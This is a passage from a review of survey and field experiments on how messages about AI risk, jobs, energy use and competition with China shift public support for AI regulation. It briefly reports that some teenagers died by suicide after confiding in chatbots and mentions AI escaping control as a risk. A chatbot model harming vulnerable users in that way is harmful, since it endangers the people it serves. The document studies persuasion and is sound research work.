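A smaller experiment included questions about two specific policies. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, described it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or if it escaped control. The frightening article described only the dangers, the hopeful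 one stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

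The ranking was different for policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum therefore overstates the result when it credits hope with creating greater support for regulation. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less.

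These results suggest that the best emotion for a campaign to evoke depends on what it demands. Frightened people may see a pause as the obvious response, whereas an agency appeals to people only if they think it would work. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, and Johanna thinks this partly explains their support. That would fit the health research in which fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action works.

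However, the study randomised the articles, not the emotions or the confidence in regulation, so people who felt afraid may have differed in other ways from people who did not. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, pointed out that the study used only one article per emotion, so some other feature of an article could have caused its effect. Johanna also asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

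Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people more likely to say they would read about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

### Warnings about jobs

A campaign could also talk about harms closer to everyday life. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concerns about work, relationships and mental health would draw more people into civic action than concerns about catastrophe, and would make AI a more salient political issue. Their evidence comes from a survey that identifies receptive groups, so it can't show how a message would affect them.

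*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It reports a preregistered experiment conducted in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups read different versions of a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, and a control group read no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two.

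In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. These are fairly large changes from reading a few paragraphs. But the question was very close to the message, since people who had just read a politician's promise to intervene were asked whether politicians should intervene.

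Support for specific policies followed a different pattern. Participants picked the policies they favoured from a list of nine, which included stronger AI regulation, breaking up large technology companies and a universal income. Every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Simply reading about the subject may have led people to pick more policies. However, participants who read the pessimistic statement were more favourable to taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one.

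#### Willingness to sign a petition

Battiston and colleagues also let people choose between a pessimistic, an optimistic and a balanced petition on the petition website Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement did not detectably change this share. The optimistic statement lowered it by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad, since the pessimistic message did not clearly discourage anyone. The optimistic statement mostly reduced signatures on the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement mostly reduced signatures on the optimistic petition. Each seems to have put some people off signing a petition that conflicted with it, without adding a similar number of signatures for its own side.

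At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to sign a petition. Across all groups, about 43% had said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample did. Battiston and colleagues could not trace signatures to individual participants, so we don't know whether any statement affected how many people signed. The gap is still a good reason to distrust studies that measure only intentions. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so a campaign may collect more signatures if its petition also acknowledges the benefits of AI.

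Participants changed their minds mainly when the statement contradicted what they already thought. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had started out optimistic. This suggests that a warning about jobs can influence people who don't already agree with it. However, participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, so they had to read it far more carefully than people read a poster. In a follow-up survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their views on policy.

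These results are somewhat discouraging for the argument that everyday harms mobilise people. The warning about jobs increased demand for government action but did not make people more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. They also cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. Seeing a threat to one's own job may therefore affect support for AI rules more than hearing a politician describe a threat to jobs in general, although neither study compared the two directly.

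### Promises, energy use and the messenger

Opponents of strict rules usually emphasise what AI could achieve. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind of message against a warning, using a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read text that framed AI as social progress, and others read text that framed it as a Pandora's box. The progress frame led to greater support for AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing film AIs had no effect of their own. Because the result compares the two frames with each other, it doesn't show whether the progress frame raised support or the Pandora's box frame lowered it.

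*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a newer experiment, which compared both kinds of message with a control group in a sample of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI can save energy, for example by running buildings more efficiently, while others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. The researchers attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist.

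All participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale of the same length. Their beliefs about AI's effect changed several times more than their support for regulation did.

| Message | Belief that AI helps the environment | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
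| AI saves energy | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| AI wastes energy | −29.4 | +5.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that the positive message lowered support for regulation, but the fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The rise of 5.4 points was significant (p = 0.027). Both are one-sided p-values, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. This is legitimate because they had registered their predictions, but the more common two-sided test would double the values to about 0.14 and 0.054, and neither result would be significant. There is very strong evidence that the messages changed beliefs, but the evidence that they changed support for regulation is fairly weak.

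The expectancy-value model described earlier offers a reason for the gap. In that model, a belief contributes to an attitude only in proportion to its weight. Dividing the change in support by the change in belief gives

4.2 / 20.5 ≈ 0.20 and 5.4 / 29.4 ≈ 0.18.

We would expect both ratios if environmental effects made up about a fifth of what people considered when they judged the regulation. The estimates are too uncertain to establish the exact fraction, and people's views of AI are different from their views of a rule about AI. But most people judge a policy on several grounds, so a message that greatly changes one belief should usually change support by much less. The same would apply to a message about extinction unless people gave survival far more weight than everything else.

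Support changed more when the message was about the policy itself. The positive message raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it had just described how such systems save energy. This is a reason for campaigns to explain what a rule would do as well as what AI might do.

It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The only outcome that clearly differed was the preference for a smart fridge. Other messengers could still matter, because scientists and journalists were both describing evidence, and neither is as strong a political cue as a party leader or the head of an AI company.

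### A race with China

One of the main arguments against strict AI rules in the United States is that China would take the lead. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, includes an early experiment on this argument. All participants first read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, and everyone gave their views on investing more in military AI and on cooperating with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages.

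One article quoted a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words, because the Musk and Hawking articles shared the warning about war but Hawking's quotation also appealed to common humanity. Opinions of Musk have also changed a great deal since 2019. And because even the control group read that an arms race had begun, we can't tell from the study how much the idea of a race itself affects opinion.

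Participants generally did not see the two policies as alternatives. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. People who read the warning from Musk were more likely to see the policies as conflicting. GovAI suggests that longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, could explain that military investment makes cooperation harder.

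The only newer experiment on the subject is a very small one. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. About half first imagined that they were the US president and had just learned of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Everyone then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. With 21 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error for a difference would be about

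1.96 × 25 × √(2/21) ≈ 15 points.

Only a huge effect would stand out from chance. The participants were also far from typical, and predicting cooperation is different from wanting it.

Pollsters have asked about the race more often. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But everyone was given the same trade-off, so the result doesn't show whether mentioning China raised or lowered support.

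### Explaining how AI goes wrong

Some advocates would rather teach people how AI causes harm than frighten them. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises advocates on framing, tested this approach in three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the experiments, which ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so the earliest participants answered before ChatGPT existed. Each person in a message group had to keep a short text on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing.

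The 32 texts included definitions of AI, metaphors, appeals to fairness, visions of a better future and attacks on a system "rigged" by the wealthy or by corporations. They all dealt with present harms, especially racial and economic bias. One metaphor compared AI to an echo of society. A version that also mentioned the interests of powerful people increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group, while the metaphor without that mention increased it by 1.75%. Texts about the people who build and run AI systems reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%.

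FrameWorks also asked about ten policies, such as letting citizens sue AI companies and creating a federal commission to regulate AI, but the results it presents for its recommendations concern only people's understanding of AI. A text explaining that AI repeats bias in its data should make people more likely to agree that AI can be biased, so these effects show that readers took in the message, but not that they became more supportive of regulation.

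Some of the effects could also be false positives, since comparing 32 texts with a control group on five kinds of question would give about eight results below the 5% threshold by chance. FrameWorks discusses results below 10% as part of a wider pattern, though it doesn't usually base recommendations on them.

The report's summary advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. That may be good advice, but the experiments didn't include an extinction message, so they aren't evidence against a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies".

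### Asking people before and after

Other studies look like experiments but have no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people about possible causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about the danger from AI, and then asked them again. The second answers are hard to interpret, because someone who mentions AI just after reading about it may simply be recalling the article.

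The Observatory also found that awareness rose from 7% in early 2023 to 12% in the middle of that year, according to its representative's comment on Johanna's study. During those months, AI was constantly in the news, and many leading researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Any of this could have caused the increase, and the figures alone can't show what one article or campaign contributed.

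In the survey at Harvard described earlier, the median estimate of catastrophic risk rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from ranges such as 40–60%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the midpoint of each range, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people move up one range. The mean rose by just 6 points, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys did not change their answer. The speaker, Nate Soares, was also one of the two researchers and a co-author of the book under discussion.

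The survey offers a hint that newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This may be because newcomers have more to learn from an hour of talk and discussion, but they may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker.

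Surveys of this kind would be better if the organisers randomly assigned half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. Nobody would then try to be consistent with an earlier answer or feel obliged to show that they had learned something. People might still want to please the speaker, so it would be even better to compare the results with those from a talk on another subject.

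Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a FrameWorks pilot, 21% of 250 people said that reading a definition of AI had changed their understanding of it. But people often misremember their earlier views, and they may say a text was informative to be polite. FrameWorks also compared answers to the same nine questions before and after people read the definition, which is better evidence, but there was no control group that read something else.

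### Effects on beliefs and on policy

The table lists the randomised experiments large enough to give useful estimates. The effects are differences from a control group, except in the study by Bingaman and colleagues, which compared two frames. The studies used different scales, so effect sizes are comparable only within a study.

| Study and message | Sample | Effect on beliefs about AI | Effect on policy support or action |
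|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: extinction headlines | 10,800 people, US and Britain | AI's capacity to cause catastrophe: +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale | Not given in the article |
| Johanna: frightening article | 1,200 people, US | Highest rating of extinction risk: 9%, against 2% | More support for a federal agency and a six-month pause |
| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement on jobs | 11,418 people, US, Germany and Italy | Mentions of job losses: +12.1 points | Government intervention: +6.7 points; willingness to sign a petition: no clear change |
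| Battiston and colleagues: optimistic statement on jobs | Same | Mentions of job losses: −2.9 points | Government intervention: −2.6 points; willingness to sign a petition: −3 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI wastes energy | 2,142 people, US | AI helps the environment: −29.4 on a 200-point scale | Regulation: +5.4 on a 200-point scale |
| Brodeur and colleagues: AI saves energy | Same | AI helps the environment: +20.5 on a 200-point scale | Regulation: −4.2 on a 200-point scale, within chance |
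| Bingaman and colleagues: "social progress" or "Pandora's box" | National online sample | Not separated from support | More support for AI under "social progress" |
| GovAI: risk of war, quoting Musk | US public | Not the main outcome | Agreement with more military AI investment: −27% |
| FrameWorks Institute: "echo" metaphor with a mention of power | 3,379 people in that round, US | Biased generative AI causes harm: +6.5% | Not given with the recommendations |

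## Whether effects last, add up and survive opposition

The effects of the politician's statements on AI and jobs had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed people again two months later. Most other message experiments include no follow-up survey and no opposing message. The effect of a real campaign also depends on how fast the effect of each exposure fades, whether repeated exposures add up, and how much of the effect opponents undo.

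### What is left after a week

In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on partisan news and surveyed the same people again to measure how long the effects lasted.

The first was about legalising marijuana. In November 2017, 7,385 Americans took a survey, 4,886 of them took another a week later, and 4,501 took a third a week after that. In the first survey, the researchers randomly gave some people a Fox News article against legalisation, an MSNBC article in favour or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinion against legalisation by 0.13 standard deviations at first and by 0.21 two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

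An effect is unlikely to grow by itself, and the two estimates are so imprecise (−0.00 to 0.27 and 0.06 to 0.36) that the true effect could have shrunk. These people also chose their own article in the second survey, so some may have read another argument against legalisation. The experiment therefore shows that some of the effect lasted two weeks, but not how much.

The other two experiments, run in July 2021, are closer to AI policy because they were about breaking up large technology companies. In one, 3,816 people read two articles, and in the other, 3,367 people watched a video clip. The material argued for breaking companies up, argued against it or was about food. People then chose which of nine companies regulators should break up. About a week later, 1,487 of the readers and 1,830 of the viewers answered the same question again without seeing any new material.

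| Message | Immediate change in companies chosen | Change after about a week | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for breaking up | +0.17 | +0.24 | All |
| Articles against | −0.21 | Near zero | Almost none |
| Video for breaking up | +0.49 | +0.23 | 47% |
| Video against | −0.31 | −0.11, within chance | 37% |

The shares are rough because the later figures have wide margins of error and come only from people who returned. But together, the four results suggest that a single message can lose about half its effect in a week, though the loss is sometimes much larger or smaller.

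The video in favour seems to have led people who already supported breaking up companies to name more of them, without creating new supporters. Immediately afterwards, 76% of its viewers wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of those who had watched a cooking clip. A yes-or-no question would not have detected the effect.

Earlier studies differ on how fast effects fade. Baum and colleagues cite research by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby in which the effects of persuasive articles fell by about half over ten days, then held steady for up to a month. They also cite studies of campaign advertising, crime and climate change in which most of the effect faded quickly. The Journalist's Resource reports that in one of these, a 2013 study of American elections, Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller concluded that advertising can have lasting effects but probably doesn't.

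The results may differ because an article gives people reasons they can remember, whereas an advertisement mostly brings a consideration to mind for a while. If so, a slogan's effects should fade more like an advertisement's. But none of these studies tested a slogan, and the effects of a phrase designed to be memorable might last longer than those of a thirty-second commercial.

### Whether repetition adds anything

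Hill and his co-authors thought that messages people receive repeatedly over a long period could be an exception and have sizeable long-term effects. Experiments have had trouble confirming this. Baum and colleagues describe a study by Matthew Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded partisan news polarised people further, but by less than the first. In another study, by Lecheler and de Vreese, a repeated frame had no more effect than a single one.

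The marijuana experiment also tested repetition. In both of the first two surveys, 1,192 people read randomly assigned articles, so the researchers could compare reading two Fox articles with reading one. But these readers were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 in each. The estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one, so the result provides almost no evidence about repetition.

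A larger sample would help show whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, but it would have to be very large. Baum and colleagues calculated that even if two articles had twice the effect of one, the simplest useful experiment would need about 12,000 people, and a repeat of their full design would need about 36,000. If the second article added only half as much as the first, the difference to detect would be half as large, and the experiment would need roughly four times as many people.

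The question matters a great deal to a campaign, as an invented example can show. Suppose that people see a slogan once a week, that each exposure adds 4 percentage points to support for a law, and that half of any gain disappears before the next exposure. The total gain would be 4 points in the first week, then

(4 × 0.5) + 4 = 6 points,

then 7, then 7.5, and it would approach but never pass

4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 points.

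If a new exposure only restores what has faded, the gain would stay at 4 points however long the campaign ran. In both cases the gain would shrink once the campaign stopped. We can't tell from existing experiments which case is closer to the truth.

### When people hear both sides

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in 2004 that most framing experiments present only one side of an issue, when the main feature of political debate is that people hear more than one. They asked people about issues such as whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some heard an argument about free speech, some an argument about public safety, and some both. Hearing a single argument shifted opinion in its favor. People who heard both tended to take the position that matched their existing values.

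Two equally strong opposing frames can cancel each other out on average even when both influence people. People who care most about safety may become surer of one answer, while those who care most about liberty may become surer of the other.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman varied the strength of the frames as well as their number. A strong frame is one that people find compelling, whether or not it is logically sound. Adults and college students gave their opinions on the extremist rally and on a plan to manage urban growth. For the growth plan, the strong frames were preserving open space (in favour) and economic costs (against). One weak frame was that voters lack the competence to decide such matters.

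The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other, but a strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more than once. When a weak frame appeared next to a strong opposing frame, it could move opinion further toward the opposing side than the strong frame did alone. People may take a weak argument as a sign that its side has no better one.

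Readers who find extinction plausible may see the warning in a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the strongest possible reason for strict rules. Others may find it far-fetched, and if they also hear that strict rules would let China take the lead, the warning could make the case for rules look weaker to them than if they had never seen it. To detect this effect, a campaign would have to test its slogan alongside opposing arguments.

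The meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner is consistent with this, since framing effects were small in the studies where frames competed. Competition may not be the only reason, because those studies could also differ from the others in topics and participants.

#### Who speaks last

In two experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman gave some people competing messages at the same time and others competing messages days or weeks apart. Simultaneous messages neutralised each other, as before. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated information carefully as they received it formed firmer opinions and gave more weight to the first message.

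The order in which the public hears two slogans can therefore change the opinions people end up with. The side that speaks shortly before a decision has an advantage with most people, but speaking first works better with attentive people.

Another experiment varied how long people waited for a reply to an earlier message and how often they received it. Among people who had formed a strong opinion, repeating the reply could backfire by reminding them of what they already believed, and a longer wait made the reply more effective. The reply worked on people with weak opinions whether it came early or late. If most people's opinions on licensing AI models are weak, a campaign that gets its message out first can't count on keeping the support it wins.

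### Persuasion in real elections

Survey respondents read a message because someone has asked them to. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by post, telephone, doorstep visit or advertising, and researchers later compare their votes or opinions with those of voters the campaign did not contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments and added nine new ones.

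| Contest and timing | Average effect in the 40 earlier experiments, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
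| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Where possible, these figures are effects on the people a campaign reached, not on everyone it tried to reach. Close to a general election, the best estimate is that contact persuades about one voter in 800. Earlier contact looks more promising, but in two experiments that measured the effect twice, it had vanished by the second measurement. Television advertisements in one experiment initially raised support for a candidate by 5.4 points, and letters in the other raised it by 3.0 points. Both later estimates were slightly below zero.

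Kalla and Broockman describe the effects of early contact and of contact in primaries as clear, which slightly overstates the evidence because both intervals include zero. The effect of early contact becomes clear (3.2 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 5.0) if they leave out one study that tested several kinds of advertising. The result for ballot measures doesn't depend on leaving out a study.

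Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. These conversations required far more attention than a poster does, but their average effect on candidate choice was also zero.

The campaigns chose voters at random, so their opponents couldn't have cancelled out the effect by replying only to the voters who had been contacted. Competition also can't be the whole explanation, because most of the primaries and ballot measures were competitive too. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them choose by the party label next to each name.

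Campaign advertisements have small effects even when researchers make sure people watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, early and late in the campaign, and among supporters of different parties.

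#### How much testing helps

Testing messages is useful to a campaign only if their effects differ enough to matter. Luke Hewitt and others examined this in 2024 using 146 experiments that American campaigns had run for their own use in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, and the differences, though small, were large enough to matter. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor predictors of which ones worked best, and what worked in one election didn't reliably work in another.

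This is a good argument for testing slogans instead of choosing them by theory or taste. Testing mostly helps campaigns that can afford to show the winning message to millions of people, because a small improvement per person makes little difference to a group that reaches only a few thousand.

A campaign can also test whom to approach. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America used early field experiments to find the voters who were easiest to persuade. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them from polls, experience and intuition. Canvassers can use such a result to skip houses, but a billboard slogan reaches everyone who passes.

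### Why little-known issues may be different

Ballot measures are a better comparison for AI rules than presidential elections, because measures usually have no party label on the ballot and many voters know little about them before the campaign starts. In one experiment included by Kalla and Broockman, Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton studied mail about twelve Oregon measures by comparing votes in precincts that did and didn't receive it. The estimated effects ranged from −0.3 to 2.8 points, and nine of the twelve were between 1.6 and 2.7. Because the experiment measured actual votes, it is unusually good evidence that a modest campaign can change decisions about policy.

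Changing how someone votes is also a demanding test of persuasion. A campaign could convince a voter that advanced AI needs a licence, and she might still vote for her usual party because she cares more about taxes. Campaigns could therefore change opinions on particular policies even though their average effect on votes in general elections is zero.

Unfamiliarity may not be enough, though. Druckman describes an experiment by Matthew Stanley and others on five issues that received little public attention, such as fracking and drone strikes. People read arguments for their position, against it or a mixture, and in each case they were more likely to keep their initial view than to change it. He also cites work by Andrew Guess and Coppock, who found consistent persuasion on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, where people hold much firmer opinions. The lack of a party label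 may therefore matter more than a lack of knowledge.

Neither advantage is permanent. As an issue becomes prominent, parties take sides and voters learn the opposing arguments. In the Swiss immigration referendum discussed in *Framing Effects*, voters responded to arguments by moving closer to their own party's position. AI companies and their opponents already pay for political advertising, so AI rules may soon become a prominent issue.

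The date of a vote on an AI law is also harder to predict than the date of an election. A campaign for a ballot measure can concentrate its advertising in the last few weeks, when there is little time for the effect to fade. Congress might vote on an AI bill next month, in two years or never. Supporters who want public opinion to be favourable when a vote happens may have to keep paying for advertising until then.

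### From one experiment to national opinion

A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. In the trial of slogans for a city crisis team, the best statement raised support by 4 percentage points. Suppose that an AI slogan has the same immediate effect, that 30% of the public see it and pay as much attention as survey respondents do, and that 40% of the effect remains after some weeks. The national change would be

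4 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.48 percentage points,

or about half a point. In the United States, that is roughly 1.3 million adults.

The figures for reach and persistence are assumptions. A persistence of 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained a week after the two technology videos, but it may be too high for longer periods, given the follow-up on AI and jobs. The table shows how much the result depends on both figures.

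| Share of the public reached | 10% of the effect left | 40% left | 80% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 points | 0.16 points | 0.32 points |
| 30% | 0.12 points | 0.48 points | 0.96 points |
| 60% | 0.24 points | 0.96 points | 1.92 points |

The starting figure of 4 points is probably too high for a slogan alone, since the statement in the trial also included an explanation of the policy. If the slogan by itself produced 2 points, every number in the table would be half as large. If a campaign used careful testing to find a slogan that produced 6 points instead of 4, it would gain 0.72 points nationally under the original assumptions, about a quarter of a point more. Doubling the reach to 60% instead would add twice that.

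Repetition could raise the total considerably if exposures add up, and opposition could wipe it out. The opposing message in the crisis-team trial lowered support by 8 points. If opponents of AI rules had an equally effective message with the same reach and persistence, and the two effects simply added together, the result would be

(4 − 8) × 0.30 × 0.40 = −0.48 percentage points.

Support for the campaign's policy would then fall even though the slogan worked. Without the slogan, support would have fallen by almost a whole point.

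Ordinary polls are too imprecise to detect changes of this size. If support is around 68%, as in the control group of the crisis-team trial, two polls would need about 67,000 respondents each to measure the change between them with a margin of error of half a point. A typical national poll has about 1,000. A campaign could therefore move opinion by half a point without detecting it, or see a 3-point rise that was due only to chance.

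## Campaigners' own message tests on AI

A campaign choosing between twenty messages can rarely afford an experiment large enough to measure the effect of each. Many campaigners therefore use cheaper tests, in which people compare or rate the messages. Several organisations published such tests of messages about AI in 2025 and 2026, and advocates of stricter rules have used the results to argue over whether to warn the public about extinction or about harms closer to everyday life.

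### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

In a MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) test, people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. A simple score for a message is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
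| AI could harm your child | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| AI could help terrorists build weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| AI could end humanity | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

Everyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one, so the scores add up to zero and some message has to come last even if all four are excellent. The warning about humanity could raise support for a law by 3 percentage points and still score −0.40 if the other three raised it by 4, 5 and 6. The scores also don't measure how strongly people feel, so they wouldn't show it if the 10 people who preferred that warning were the only ones willing to march.

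In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff test with 1,063 Americans. They came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The group wants public pressure to lead to rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies.

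The team wrote three messages on each of six themes and kept all 18 similar in length. Each person made 15 choices from random sets of four, based on which message would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each message therefore appeared

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

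With so many views, each message's score should be fairly precise, but a theme's average depends on only three sentences. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one message that did badly, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Three other sentences about extinction could also have produced a different average.

### Why extinction came last

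Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thoughts of death, as terror management theory predicts. The second is that an AI takeover resembles nothing in people's own lives. The third is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but most people would guess far less. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace may therefore find a warning about superintelligence unrealistic.

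The ranking fits all three explanations but can't show which is right, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI. The explanation that people turn away from reminders of death fits least well, because it predicts that they would also avoid the subjects of weapons of mass destruction and suicide. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction beat messages about inequality, and focus group participants kept returning to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

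Familiarity seems a better explanation, since most people can easily imagine losing a job or a child. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they count among the films that mobilised the public. Its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so they could picture the threat more easily.

The team also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when many leading researchers signed a statement on the risk, but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Tragedies attract attention, but a comparison between a news event and a public statement is weak evidence of how two campaign messages would compare.

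A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, adds that motivating stories need someone to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors. The post also cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more messages about existential risk. However, Trippenbach and colleagues describe this concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. Even if concern did fall, that would not show that the messages caused it.

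### When rankings match persuasion

A ranking like Seismic's is useful only if people can tell what would persuade them. In the crisis-team trial, MaxDiff and the randomised comparison produced the same best and worst slogans but ordered those in between differently. This suggests that the top and bottom of Seismic's ranking are most likely to be right. But the crisis-team slogans all promoted one measure, and the trial tested whether people supported it, whereas Seismic's respondents had to predict their own actions. People do this badly, as the gap between promised and actual signatures in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed.

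That experiment's warning about jobs did not make people more willing to sign, which is also a reason to be careful about the success of the jobs theme. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which may explain the result.

Another cheap way to test an argument is to ask people for their opinion, show them the argument and ask again. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, compared this method with a standard experiment, in which each person sees at most one argument and answers once. They tested arguments about making Washington, D.C. a state and about letting the US government negotiate drug prices.

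| Argument | Change in support, separate groups | Change in support, same people asked again |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
| Negotiating prices could limit access to new drugs | −23 points | −51 points |

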